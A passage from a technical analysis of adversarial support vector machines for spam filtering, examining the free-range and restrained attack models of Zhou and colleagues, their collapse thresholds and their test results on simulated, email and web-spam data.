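Such shifts are routine. *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification* (Hsu, Chang and Lin, 2003) advises beginners to scale every feature linearly to the range from −1 to +1 or from 0 to 1. Under the restrained model, those two options can lead to opposite attacks. The table gives the fraction of the gap that the attacker can cover for each word in the invented filter after scaling, with C_ξ = C_δ = 1. As before, the ranges are 0 to 4 for "free", 0 to 2 for "money" and 0 to 3 for "george".

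| Word | Spam value | Target value | Fraction, scaled to 0 to 1 | Fraction, scaled to −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| money | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |
| george | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the first scaling, the spammer can reduce "free" and "money" but cannot add "george". With the second, the spammer can add "george" but cannot change the other two words, because their spam values happen to lie in the middle of their ranges, which the scaling turns into zero.

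Centring a feature on its average has a similar effect, because it puts many values close to zero. The Canberra formula can be very sensitive when both values are near zero, according to *Canberra*, a documentation page for the Rubix ML machine-learning library. If C_ξ = C_δ = 1 and the target is 0.05, a malicious value of 0.01 can move a third of the way to the target, but a value of −0.01 cannot move at all.

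Setting C_δ = 0 removes the dependence, since every feature can then cover the same fraction C_ξ of its gap. But the model would no longer limit distant features to proportionately smaller moves. Another option is to divide the gap by the feature's range, x_max,j − x_min,j, instead of by |x_ij| + |x^t_ij|. As long as both values lie within the range, the result is still between 0 and 1, and shifting or rescaling the feature doesn't change it. The defender would then have to choose minimum and maximum values, as in the free-range model.

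### Words missing from the message

Zero values cause a problem even when the feature has a natural zero point. If exactly one of x_ij and x^t_ij is zero, the gap equals the sum of the absolute values, so r_ij = 1 however small the other value is. The attacker can then move the feature by at most a fraction C_ξ (1 − C_δ) of the gap. At C_δ = 1, the attacker cannot move the feature at all, whatever the value of C_ξ.

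Zhou and colleagues mention that a feature cannot move at C_δ = 1 if its value and its target have opposite signs. For spam, it matters more that a word the message doesn't contain cannot move either. Its value is 0, while the benign centroid is above 0 if at least one legitimate training message contains the word. A defender who sets C_δ = 1 therefore assumes that spammers cannot add new words to their messages.

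At C_δ = 1, the restrained model sets the displacement to zero for every word that a message lacks. This rules out the standard good-word attack, because good words are rare in spam and a typical spam message lacks most of them before the attack. Jorgensen and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2012 paper, also describe the good-word attack as a displacement, where the added words are the difference between the original and altered messages.

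In the example, the model's worst case at C_δ = 1 was a score of 1.45, but a spammer who appends "george" twice gets a score of about −1.5. The defender has trained against an adversary who cuts down on "free" and "money" and never tries the easier attack of appending "george".

Messages in Spambase usually lack most of the words the dataset tracks. Its documentation, *SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999), lists a minimum of zero for all 48 word features and an average below 1% for 47 of them. Any word that appears in a 100-word message makes up at least 1% of it, so these low averages suggest that most of the words are missing from most short messages.

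Removing words is also difficult under this model. If the target is a sampled legitimate message that doesn't contain "free", then x^t_ij = 0 and the spammer cannot reduce the word's value at all when C_δ = 1. Only words that appear in both messages can change in value. If the target is instead a centroid at which "free" has a small value of 0.1, the spammer can lower a value of 2 by only about 0.18. In practice, a spammer can lower it by the full 2 by writing "fr3e" throughout the message.

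With C_δ below 1, the adversary can add missing words, but cannot raise them above the target value. At C_δ = 0.5 and C_ξ = 1, a missing word can rise to half its average in legitimate mail. Suppose a good word makes up 0.1% of legitimate mail on average. Adding it once to a 100-word spam message makes it about 1% of the message, ten times that average, so even the strongest restrained attack does not allow this. An actual spammer adds whole words rather than making tiny changes to many words at once, as the modelled adversary does.

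The choice of which parameter to tune therefore affects whether the attack can add new words. Tuning C_δ with C_ξ = 1 allows some new words whenever C_δ is below 1, whereas tuning C_ξ with C_δ = 1 never allows any. Fixing C_δ at 1 also freezes every feature whose value and target have opposite signs, which probably explains why one of the simulated tests gave almost the same results at every C_ξ. A defender who wants to assume a weaker attack without ruling out new words could set C_δ separately for each feature, using zero for words that spammers can easily add.

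### Features already at their target

A more serious fault appears when a malicious point already has the target value for some feature. The adversary should then have no reason to move it. But with x^t_ij − x_ij = 0, the published constraint becomes

0 ≤ 0 × δ_ij ≤ 0,

which is true for every δ_ij. The feature can move any distance in either direction, well past the target and even past the walls of the feature box.

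The quadratic program then sets w_j to zero. Otherwise the adversary could lower the score without limit, and the hinge loss would be infinite. The equality in the program also forces w_j to be zero, because its left-hand side is zero whatever u_ij and v_ij are. Since all malicious points share the same weights, a single match in one training message is enough to remove the feature from the classifier.

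Exact matches are common when many values are zero. If no legitimate training message contains a word, that word's value at the benign centroid is 0. Every spam message without the word then matches the target exactly, and the program sets the word's weight to zero, even though a filter should look for words that appear only in spam. This is more likely with small training sets, and the Spambase samples had only about 230 messages, of which roughly 140 would be legitimate.

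Sampled targets are worse, because most words are missing from both a given spam message and a given legitimate one. With enough pairs, every word would match in at least one pair, and the filter could use none of the words. Since Zhou and colleagues report that random benign targets gave results similar to the centroid's, their code presumably handled these features separately.

The repair is to set δ_ij = 0 whenever x_ij = x^t_ij. It follows from an assumption that Zhou and colleagues state just before their constraint,

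|δ_ij| ≤ |x^t_ij − x_ij|,

but leave out of the optimisation problem. When the gap is zero, this inequality allows no movement. In the published program, the defender can apply the repair by deleting the equality for that feature and point, along with the term e_ij u_ij in the bound on t_i.

If both values are zero, r_ij is also undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Any finite value will work, since the formula multiplies r_ij by a gap of zero. SciPy treats r_ij as zero in this case. A program that computes r_ij without checking for zero divided by zero may produce an error or an invalid number.

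The split form needs no other repair, because when the gap is zero, l_ij and h_ij both equal x_ij, so the feature stays fixed and keeps whatever weight the data justify. This form is also safer when the gap is tiny but not zero. With a gap of 0.0001, the published program may need a u_ij 10,000 times as large as the weight, multiplied by an e_ij of at most 0.00000001. The exact solution is still correct, but a numerical solver can lose accuracy when it combines numbers of such different sizes.

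## How the attack model moves the boundary, and when the classifier collapses

A data set of two points shows how each attack model affects the boundary. Its one feature ranges from −2 to 2, with a benign point at −1 and a malicious point at +1. The soft-margin constant C is large, so training allows margin violations only when they are unavoidable.

The ordinary SVM puts the boundary at 0, halfway between the points. The nearest point on either side is at a distance of 1, which is half the width of the margin.

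Under a free-range attack with C_f = 0.3, the malicious point at 1 can move up to 30% of the 3 units to the wall at −2. Its worst position is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The AD-SVM has to separate −1 from 0.1, so its boundary is at −0.45 and the half-width is 0.55.

In this example, the restrained attack has the benign point as its target, with C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5. Since r = 1, the malicious point can move up to half of the 2 units to its target. At worst, it reaches 0, which puts the boundary at −0.5 with a half-width of 0.5.

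| Training | Worst position | Boundary | Half-width | Boundary to original malicious point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 1, C_δ = 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. The half-width of 0.55 is the distance from the boundary to the malicious point after the defender has moved it, so it can't be compared directly with the ordinary SVM's half-width of 1 to judge resistance to attack. The malicious point's actual position is 1.45 from the boundary, so an attacker must move it by more than 1.45 to get it past the classifier, compared with 1 for the ordinary SVM. The benign point is now only 0.55 from the boundary, down from 1. With one feature, the distances from the boundary to the two original points always add up to 2, and the attack model only changes how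 that total is split between them.

The boundary moves because the adversary can alter only one class. If the benign point could also cover 30% of the distance to its far wall, it would move to −0.1, and the boundary would return to 0 with a half-width of 0.1. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar general result for two normally distributed classes with the same spread in every direction. When the attacker can move any input a distance ε and the classes are equally common, the best classifier for unaltered data is also the best one under attack. If one class is rarer, the best boundary under attack moves towards it, so the classifier assigns more inputs to the common class.

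### A penalty on the weights

With more than one feature, the attack model also changes how much the classifier relies on each of them. For the free-range attack, this effect becomes visible after rewriting the worst-case score. Let c be the centre of the feature box and h_j half the range of feature j. The worst-case score of a malicious point is then

w·[(1 − C_f) x_i + C_f c] + b − C_f Σ_j h_j |w_j|.

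The first part is the score of the point after it has moved a fraction C_f of the way to the centre of the box. The sum at the end is an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute values of the weights, each scaled in proportion to its feature's range. In the two-point example, c = 0 and h = 2, so at C_f = 0.3 the worst-case score is 0.7w + b − 0.6w = 0.1w + b, which is the score of a point at 0.1.

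The penalty is one-sided because it appears only in the losses of malicious points. To avoid a loss, a malicious point, once moved towards the centre, must score at least 1 + C_f Σ_j h_j |w_j|, while a benign point must still score −1 or less. Adjusting the constant b cannot offset the penalty, because any change in b that makes the first condition easier to meet makes the second harder.

The ordinary regularisation term, ½||w||², has zero slope at w_j = 0, so putting a small weight on a feature barely increases the term, and any feature that helps at all usually gets some weight. The L1 penalty has a constant slope right down to zero, so a feature's best weight is exactly zero if adding weight would reduce the loss at a lower rate than that slope. Measuring a feature in grams instead of kilograms also changes its contribution to ½||w||² but leaves its L1 penalty, h_j |w_j|, the same.

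*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) reports the same contrast in regression on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables. Training against an attacker with a separate limit for each variable gave nearly the same coefficients as the Lasso, which uses an L1 penalty, including many exact zeros. Training against an attacker with a limit on straight-line distance gave results close to ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients.

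However, the penalty in an AD-SVM does not always make the weights smaller. In the two-point example, the weight is 1 for the ordinary SVM and 1/0.55, or about 1.82, for the free-range one. The penalty sits inside the hinge loss, where it raises the score that a malicious point needs. With a single feature and a large C, only a larger weight can reach that score. A malicious point that already reaches the higher score adds no penalty.

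With more than one feature, the penalty shifts weight from one to another. Suppose the two points have a second feature, also −1 for the benign point and +1 for the malicious one, but with a range from −5 to 5. The ordinary SVM gives both features a weight of 0.5. At C_f = 0.3, the malicious point can fall to 0.1 on the first feature and −0.8 on the second, which leaves gaps of 1.1 and 0.2 between it and the benign point. The free-range AD-SVM sets its weights in proportion to these gaps, at 1.76 and 0.32. Once C_f reaches 1/3, the attacker can close the gap on the second feature completely, so that feature gets zero weight and the classifier is the same as one trained on the first feature alone.

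Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. It shrinks each gap by a fixed amount and sets to zero any gap that would change sign. Dobriban and colleagues find that it also gives the best linear classifier for their two normally distributed classes when the attacker has a separate limit for each feature. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) similarly shows that training by gradient descent with a linear loss draws a feature's weight towards zero when the attack radius exceeds that feature's mean.

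The restrained attack also adds a weighted sum of absolute weights to the loss, but the coefficient on each weight depends on a malicious point's distance to its target instead of its distance to the limit of the feature's range. If the point already matches its target on a feature, that feature adds nothing to the sum for that point, however wide its range.

### When the free-range classifier collapses

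If the attacker can close the gap on every feature, all the weights are zero and the classifier collapses. When the two classes are the same size, there is an exact formula for the C_f at which this happens.

Suppose there are n malicious and n benign training points, all inside the feature box. For feature j, let D_j be the distance between the two class means, and let L_j be the distance from the malicious mean to the wall of the box on the benign side, toward which an attacker would move malicious points.

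1. With w = 0 and any b between −1 and 1, each malicious point has a loss of 1 − b and each benign point a loss of 1 + b. The total is 2n.
2. For any other w and b, a malicious point's loss is at least 1 minus its worst-case score, and a benign point's loss is at least 1 plus its score. The total is therefore at least 2n − nG, where G is the average worst-case score of the malicious points minus the average score of the benign ones. The constant b cancels out of G.
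3. G is a sum with one term per feature. If the weight has the sign that tells the classes apart, the term is |w_j| (D_j − C_f L_j). With the opposite sign the term is never positive.
4. If C_f L_j ≥ D_j for every feature, G cannot be positive, so no weights bring the total loss below 2n. Any weight other than zero would also add to ½||w||², so the optimum is w = 0.
5. If C_f L_j < D_j for some feature, a small weight on it reduces the loss in proportion to the weight, while ½||w||² grows only with its square. A small enough weight is then an improvement, so w = 0 is not optimal.

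The classifier therefore collapses once C_f reaches

max over j of D_j / L_j.

In the two-point example, the means are 2 apart and the wall is 3 away from the malicious point, so the threshold is 2/3. Adding the second feature gives ratios of 2/3 and 2/6, but the threshold stays at 2/3 because one usable feature is enough to keep the classifier working.

The formula means that the classifier collapses when the attacker can move the mean of the malicious points exactly onto the mean of the benign ones. The benign mean is never further away than the wall behind it, so no ratio can exceed 1, and at C_f = 1 the attacker always succeeds. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar result for regression: adversarial training sets all coefficients to zero if and only if the attack radius reaches a certain value. For equal numbers of +1 and −1 outcomes, with a separate limit for each variable and no constant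 term, that value works out to half the largest distance between the class means on any one variable. It is half the distance because their attacker can move both classes toward each other.

C does not appear in the threshold, so a defender cannot prevent collapse by penalising errors more heavily. It does affect the approach to collapse. Close to the threshold every training point lies inside the margin, and the size of each weight is

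|w_j| = C n max(0, D_j − C_f L_j).

In the two-point example with C = 100, the weight rises from 1 at C_f = 0 to about 14 at C_f = 0.62, as the gap available for the AD-SVM's margin narrows. It then falls linearly to zero at C_f = 2/3. A defender who increased C_f in steps of 0.1 would go from a working classifier at 0.6 to a useless one at 0.7.

The ratios for the invented spam filter show which features last longest. The table uses the spam message and the benign centroid from the earlier examples as the two class means.

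| Word | Malicious mean | Benign mean | Wall on the benign side | D_j / L_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| money | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| george | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

For a word typical of spam, the wall is at zero and the benign mean is usually close to it, so the ratio is high. For a good word, the wall is the highest share the word can take, which is typically far above its average in legitimate mail, so the ratio is low. As C_f rises, free-range training therefore tends to stop using good words well before it stops using words like "free". This order is sensible for a filter that faces good-word attacks, although it comes from the shape of the data and not from any knowledge of what spammers find easy. The order also depends on the range of each word. If one unusual message stretched the range of "george" to 30, the ratio for that word would fall to 0.03, and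 even a very mild assumed attack could remove it from the filter.

### Classes of unequal size

When w = 0 and most training points are benign, the total loss is smallest at b = −1, which labels every input benign. If most are malicious, the loss is smallest at b = 1, and the classifier blocks everything. About 39% of the messages in Spambase are spam, so a filter that collapsed after training on a representative sample would let all the spam through. If the classes are the same size, any b from −1 to 1 is optimal, and the label depends on which value the solver returns.

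In *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy*, Rifkin, Pontil and Verri (1999) worked out when an ordinary SVM has this kind of solution. If the classes are the same size, w = 0 is optimal exactly when their means coincide. If the classes differ in size, w = 0 is optimal exactly when the mean of the smaller class equals some weighted average of the larger class's points in which no point has more than 1/k of the total weight, where k is the size of the smaller class. Neither condition depends on C.

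This result also holds for the AD-SVM, because the worst-case loss for any w is at least as high as the loss for any one set of allowed displacements. If the attacker can move the malicious points to where an ordinary SVM would have w = 0, the AD-SVM therefore has w = 0 too. The ordinary mean is one of the permitted weighted averages, so the formula for equal classes gives the latest point at which a classifier with unequal classes collapses, though it may collapse much earlier.

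For example, if two benign points at −1.5 and −0.5 replace the one at −1, the benign mean is still −1 and the formula still gives 2/3. But with only one malicious point, a weighted average can put all its weight on the benign point at −0.5, so the attacker only has to move the malicious point to −0.5. It gets there at C_f = 0.5, and from that value on the classifier labels everything benign, including the original malicious point at +1.

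Rifkin and colleagues considered the condition too stringent to expect in practice, which is reasonable for ordinary training data because the means of two real classes hardly ever coincide. But an AD-SVM routinely meets it, because the defender chooses how far the malicious points can move, and a large enough C_f always brings the classes together. This shows up in test results as an accuracy that stays exactly the same however strong the simulated attack is, as Zhou and colleagues found at their highest settings of C_f on three of four data sets.

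A collapsed classifier is perfectly robust in one sense, because no alteration of an input can change its label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses constant classifiers as an example of models that are robust but have a high error rate. It also shows that when the class means are close together, every linear classifier with a low error rate is easy to fool with small changes. A defender with such data cannot get both robustness and a low error rate by choosing a better C_f.

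### Why a restrained attack stops at its target

A free-range attack can move malicious points past the benign data. At C_f = 0.9, the malicious point in the example moves to −1.7, while the benign point is at −1. In a restrained attack, a feature can cover at most a fraction m_ij of the gap to its target. Since m_ij is never more than 1, the feature cannot go beyond the target.

In the example, m = C_ξ (1 − C_δ). The worst position is 1 − 2m, and the boundary is at −m with a half-width of 1 − m. The boundary approaches the benign point as the assumed attack gets stronger, but some separation remains for every m below 1. The classifier collapses only at m = 1, which requires C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.

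At that setting, a restrained AD-SVM whose attack target is the benign centroid always collapses, because the attacker can move every malicious point there. Below that setting, the classifier does not collapse on classes of equal size if, on at least one feature, all the malicious values lie on the same side of the centroid and at least one of them cannot reach it. The mean of the malicious points then stays on that side whatever the attacker does, so the feature still helps separate the classes.

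If the malicious values lie on both sides of the target, the attacker can do more. Suppose two malicious points lie 3 above and 1 below the benign centroid on some feature, so their mean is 1 above it, and each can move up to two-thirds of the way to the centroid. The attacker moves the higher point down to 1 above the centroid and leaves the other where it is. Their mean is now at the centroid, and the feature is useless to the classifier even though neither point has reached the centroid. If the attacker can do this on every feature, the restrained classifier collapses with m well below 1.

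The restrained model is safer mainly when the classes are far apart. When they overlap, many features have malicious values on both sides of the centroid, and the model protects less well against collapse. Unequal classes also weaken this protection, since the attacker may only need to reach some of the benign points rather than their mean.

### Conservativeness and the shifted threshold

Zhou and colleagues call a classifier "paranoid" when it anticipates severe attacks but meets only mild ones. Its conservativeness is the extra false alarms that a defender accepts in exchange for fewer missed attacks. In the two-point example with C_f = 0.3, the ordinary SVM and the AD-SVM disagree only about inputs between −0.45 and 0. At −0.3, for example, the AD-SVM catches a disguised attack that the ordinary SVM would miss, but it also raises a false alarm on a legitimate input. Whether the exchange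 is worthwhile depends on how many inputs of each kind fall in that strip and how much harm each error does. If attackers don't alter their data, the strip may contain almost only legitimate inputs.

Kantarcioglu and Xi conclude that the boundary should be close to the good class, but not so close that it causes too many false positives. In their illustration with simulated data, the AD-SVM misclassified a few good objects and blocked most of the bad ones, both before and after the attack.

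However, assuming a stronger attacker can make the classifier less conservative. In the example with benign points at −1.5 and −0.5, a C_f of 0.49 and a very large C put the boundary at about −0.485, so the classifier blocks almost everything to the right of the benign data. When C_f rises slightly to 0.5, the classifier blocks nothing, so it raises no false alarms but also detects no attacks.

A defender could also accept more false alarms by training an ordinary SVM and lowering the score at which it blocks an input. With one feature, this simpler method achieves exactly the same result without an attack model in the quadratic program. In the two-point example, the ordinary SVM's score is x, and blocking every input that scores at least −0.45 gives the same classifier as free-range training with C_f = 0.3.

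With several features, lowering the threshold moves the boundary without turning it, so it can replace an AD-SVM only if the attack model leaves the direction of w unchanged. In the setting of Dobriban and colleagues, where the classes spread equally in every direction and the attacker can move a point only a limited straight-line distance, the best weights point from one class mean to the other. Letting the attacker alter only one class shifts the best linear boundary without turning it, so changing the threshold is enough. It is also enough for two compact classes under a restrained attack if the attacker can close the same fraction of the gap in every feature, because the malicious points then move straight towards the benign ones.

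The boundary's direction changes when the attacker can close the gap more easily on some features than on others. In the two-feature example, where the ranges are −2 to 2 and −5 to 5, an attacker with C_f = 0.5 can move the malicious point to (−0.5, −2). With the ordinary weights of 0.5 and 0.5, that point scores −1.25, while the benign point at (−1, −1) scores −1, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack also blocks the benign point. The AD-SVM gives the second feature zero weight, puts its boundary at −0.75 on the first, and classifies both points correctly. Free-range training separates the attacked point from the benign one for every C_f between 4/9 and 2/3, where no threshold on the ordinary scores can.

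Correlated features have a similar effect. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the best robust weights for two normally distributed classes as Σ⁻¹(μ − εz*), where Σ is the shared covariance matrix, ε is the size of the attack and z* is its worst direction. Without an attack, the weights are Σ⁻¹μ. These two weight vectors point in the same direction only if z* is parallel to μ.

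*Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers* (Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz, 2006) had already shown the limits of moving only the threshold, even without an attacker. It compared classifiers by their ROC curves, which plot the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged. Retraining an SVM with different penalties for the two kinds of error and also moving the threshold gave better curves than moving the threshold of a single trained SVM.

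Penalising the two kinds of error differently does not reproduce an AD-SVM either. Masnadi-Shirazi, Vasconcelos and Iranmehr (2012), in *Cost-sensitive Support Vector Machines*, point out that different penalties have little effect when the training data are separable and the penalties are large. No point then falls short of the margin, so no penalty applies. In the two-point example, penalising a missed attack a hundred times as heavily as a false alarm leaves the boundary at 0. An attack model moves the boundary because it changes the positions of the points rather than the penalties for misclassifying them.

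A fair test of an AD-SVM would therefore compare it with an ordinary SVM whose threshold gives the same number of false alarms. If the AD-SVM then caught attacks that the ordinary SVM missed, its different weights would be the reason. Zhou and colleagues compared their 2012 learners with a standard SVM and a one-class SVM, which learns from a single class, and reported overall accuracy. Those figures combine the benefit of better weights with that of a lower threshold, and a defender can lower the threshold without an attack model.

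## Tests on simulated data, email spam and web spam

In 2012 Zhou and colleagues compared both AD-SVMs with an ordinary SVM and a one-class SVM on two simulated data sets and two collections of real spam. They trained every classifier on unaltered data, then altered the malicious points in the test data and measured each classifier's accuracy, the share of all test points it labeled correctly.

### The test attack

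The test attack moves each malicious point x_i part of the way towards x⁻_i, a benign point drawn at random from the test set:

δ_ij = f_attack (x⁻_ij − x_ij).

Each malicious point stays in place when f_attack = 0, moves halfway to the benign point at 0.5, and becomes an exact copy of it at 1.

When a spammer pads spam with text from a legitimate message, its word percentages move toward those of the legitimate message. Joining a 100-word spam message to a 100-word legitimate one averages their percentages, which corresponds to f_attack = 0.5. At 0.7, legitimate text makes up 70% of the words. At 1, no spam is left, so nobody would carry out that attack. Some other features in Spambase, such as the longest run of capital letters, don't average in this way.

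In the invented filter, the spam message scores 2.5 and the benign centroid scores −2.125. If the random benign point were at the centroid, the message would get through once f_attack exceeded 2.5/4.625, or about 0.54.

Zhou and colleagues chose a test attack that matches neither of their training models, to avoid biasing the results, but it is much closer to the restrained model. The average of many random benign points is the benign centroid, so the average displacement is f_attack times the gap to the centroid. A restrained attack with C_δ = 0 and C_ξ = f_attack allows exactly that movement. The test never pushes points towards a far corner of the feature box, which is what free-range training prepares for.

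### Simulated data

Each simulated set has two features and two normally distributed classes, and each result is an average over 100 random runs. The table shows accuracy on the first set, in which the classes are well separated. It omits the results at f_attack = 1, where every classifier scored 0.500.

| Classifier | f_attack = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.751 | 0.502 |
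| One-class SVM | 1.000 | 0.873 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.512 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.641 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.930 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.7 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.505 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.567 |
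| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.954 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.1 | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.878 |

The ordinary SVM's boundary runs about midway between the classes, so an attack that moves malicious points halfway to the benign class leaves them scattered around the boundary. The SVM then detects half of them and labels all the benign points correctly, for an accuracy of 0.75. At f_attack = 0.7, it detects almost none of the malicious points.

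C_f and C_δ are on different scales, so results at C_f = 0.5 and C_δ = 0.5 are not directly comparable. It is fairer to compare settings that lose the same accuracy on unaltered data. Among settings that lose none, the best result at f_attack = 0.7 is 0.641 for the free-range model and 0.758 for the restrained model. With a loss of about half a percentage point, the corresponding results are 0.930 and 0.954. The restrained model does better in both comparisons, but Zhou and colleagues tried only five values of each parameter, and a C_f between 0.3 and 0.5 might have eliminated the difference in the first.

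In the second set the classes overlap near the boundary. For this one, Zhou and colleagues fixed C_δ at 1 and varied C_ξ.

| Classifier | f_attack = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.932 | 0.859 | 0.715 | 0.575 |
| One-class SVM | 0.936 | 0.758 | 0.611 | 0.527 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.928 | 0.884 | 0.771 | 0.609 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 0.859 | 0.848 | 0.807 | 0.687 |
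| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.638 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.575 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.935 | 0.860 | 0.721 | 0.578 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 0.932 | 0.860 | 0.719 | 0.575 |

The restrained AD-SVM performs practically the same as the ordinary SVM here, whatever the value of C_ξ. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the difficulty of the data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because free-range training with C_f = 0.1 gained 5.6 percentage points at f_attack = 0.5 on the same data and lost only 0.4 points without an attack.

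A more likely cause is C_δ = 1, which prevents any movement in a feature whose malicious value and benign target have opposite signs. The published plots show both classes lying around zero, so many features would have been unable to move and the training would have assumed hardly any attack. This is an inference, which a run with a smaller C_δ would test. Whatever the cause, the free-range model with C_f = 0.1 beat every restrained setting tried under attack, so these results do not support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the restrained model is more robust on this set.

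### Email spam

Hopkins and colleagues assembled Spambase at Hewlett-Packard Labs in June and July 1999, and 39.4% of its messages are spam. Zhou and colleagues used half of the collection for testing, trained on a random tenth of the other half, and averaged the results of ten runs. The ordinary SVM appears twice in the table because they ran it again for the restrained experiment.

| Classifier | f_attack = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
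|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM, free-range experiment | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.742 | 0.680 | 0.586 |
| Ordinary SVM, restrained experiment | 0.884 | 0.812 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.591 |
| One-class SVM, free-range experiment | 0.695 | 0.686 | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.572 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.593 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.588 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.591 |
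| Free-range, C_f = 0.7 | 0.859 | 0.847 | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.592 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.598 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.9 | 0.874 | 0.821 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.579 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.7 | 0.888 | 0.860 | 0.821 | 0.776 | 0.581 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.586 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.3 | 0.867 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.809 | 0.590 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.1 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.597 |

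Both AD-SVMs withstand attack much better than the ordinary SVM. At f_attack = 0.7, the free-range version with C_f = 0.5 and the restrained version with C_δ = 0.5 both score 0.804, while the SVM scores 0.680 and 0.686 in the two experiments. With the same settings, the AD-SVMs score 0.870 and 0.874 on unaltered mail, about a point below the SVM. The two versions are roughly tied on Spambase. The restrained version leads by 1.3 points at f_attack = 0.5, but the ordinary SVM's score differs by 1.9 points between the two experiments at that strength.

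Free-range training did not collapse here, even at C_f = 0.9. This fits the collapse threshold derived earlier, which is high when some spam words rarely occur in legitimate mail.

None of these classifiers was a good spam filter by the standards of Spambase, for which UCI gives a typical error of about 7%. The ordinary SVM got nearly 12% of unaltered messages wrong, probably because it was trained on only about 230 messages. A filter that never blocks anything would score 0.606, higher than any score in the last column.

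### Web spam

The web-spam collection comes from the website of LIBSVM, a widely used SVM package. The collection's creators gathered the benign pages by following links at random from well-known sites. Each feature counts how often one byte value, roughly one character, occurs on a page. Zhou and colleagues again averaged results over ten runs, each trained on 3,500 pages. As with the overlapping simulated data, they fixed C_δ at 1 and varied C_ξ.

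| Classifier | f_attack = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM, free-range experiment | 0.874 | 0.769 | 0.644 | 0.534 | 0.427 |
| Ordinary SVM, restrained experiment | 0.871 | 0.769 | 0.659 | 0.512 | 0.428 |
| One-class SVM, free-range experiment | 0.685 | 0.438 | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.727 | 0.591 | 0.463 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.732 | 0.643 | 0.436 |
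| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.649 | 0.617 | 0.658 | 0.572 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.1 | 0.873 | 0.822 | 0.699 | 0.552 | 0.435 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.3 | 0.870 | 0.837 | 0.748 | 0.597 | 0.444 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.641 | 0.454 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.7 | 0.841 | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
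| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 0.822 | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.671 | 0.478 |

The restrained model clearly outperforms the free-range model this time. On unaltered pages, the restrained model with C_ξ = 0.5 scores 0.855 and the free-range model with C_f = 0.3 scores 0.760, compared with about 0.87 for the ordinary SVM. At f_attack = 0.7, these restrained and free-range models score almost the same. With C_ξ = 0.7, the restrained model beats every free-range setting at every attack strength from 0 to 0.7.

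C_ξ affects the results here, although C_δ = 1 as before. Character counts are never negative, and most pages contain the common characters, so few of the important features have opposite signs or a zero on one side only. The restrained adversary can therefore move them.

The classifier with a constant accuracy of 0.606 labels every page spam, and about 60.6% of the pages are spam. Although it does not distinguish spam from other pages, it has the highest accuracy in the column for f_attack = 1 and beats the ordinary SVM at f_attack = 0.7.

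### Estimating the false alarms

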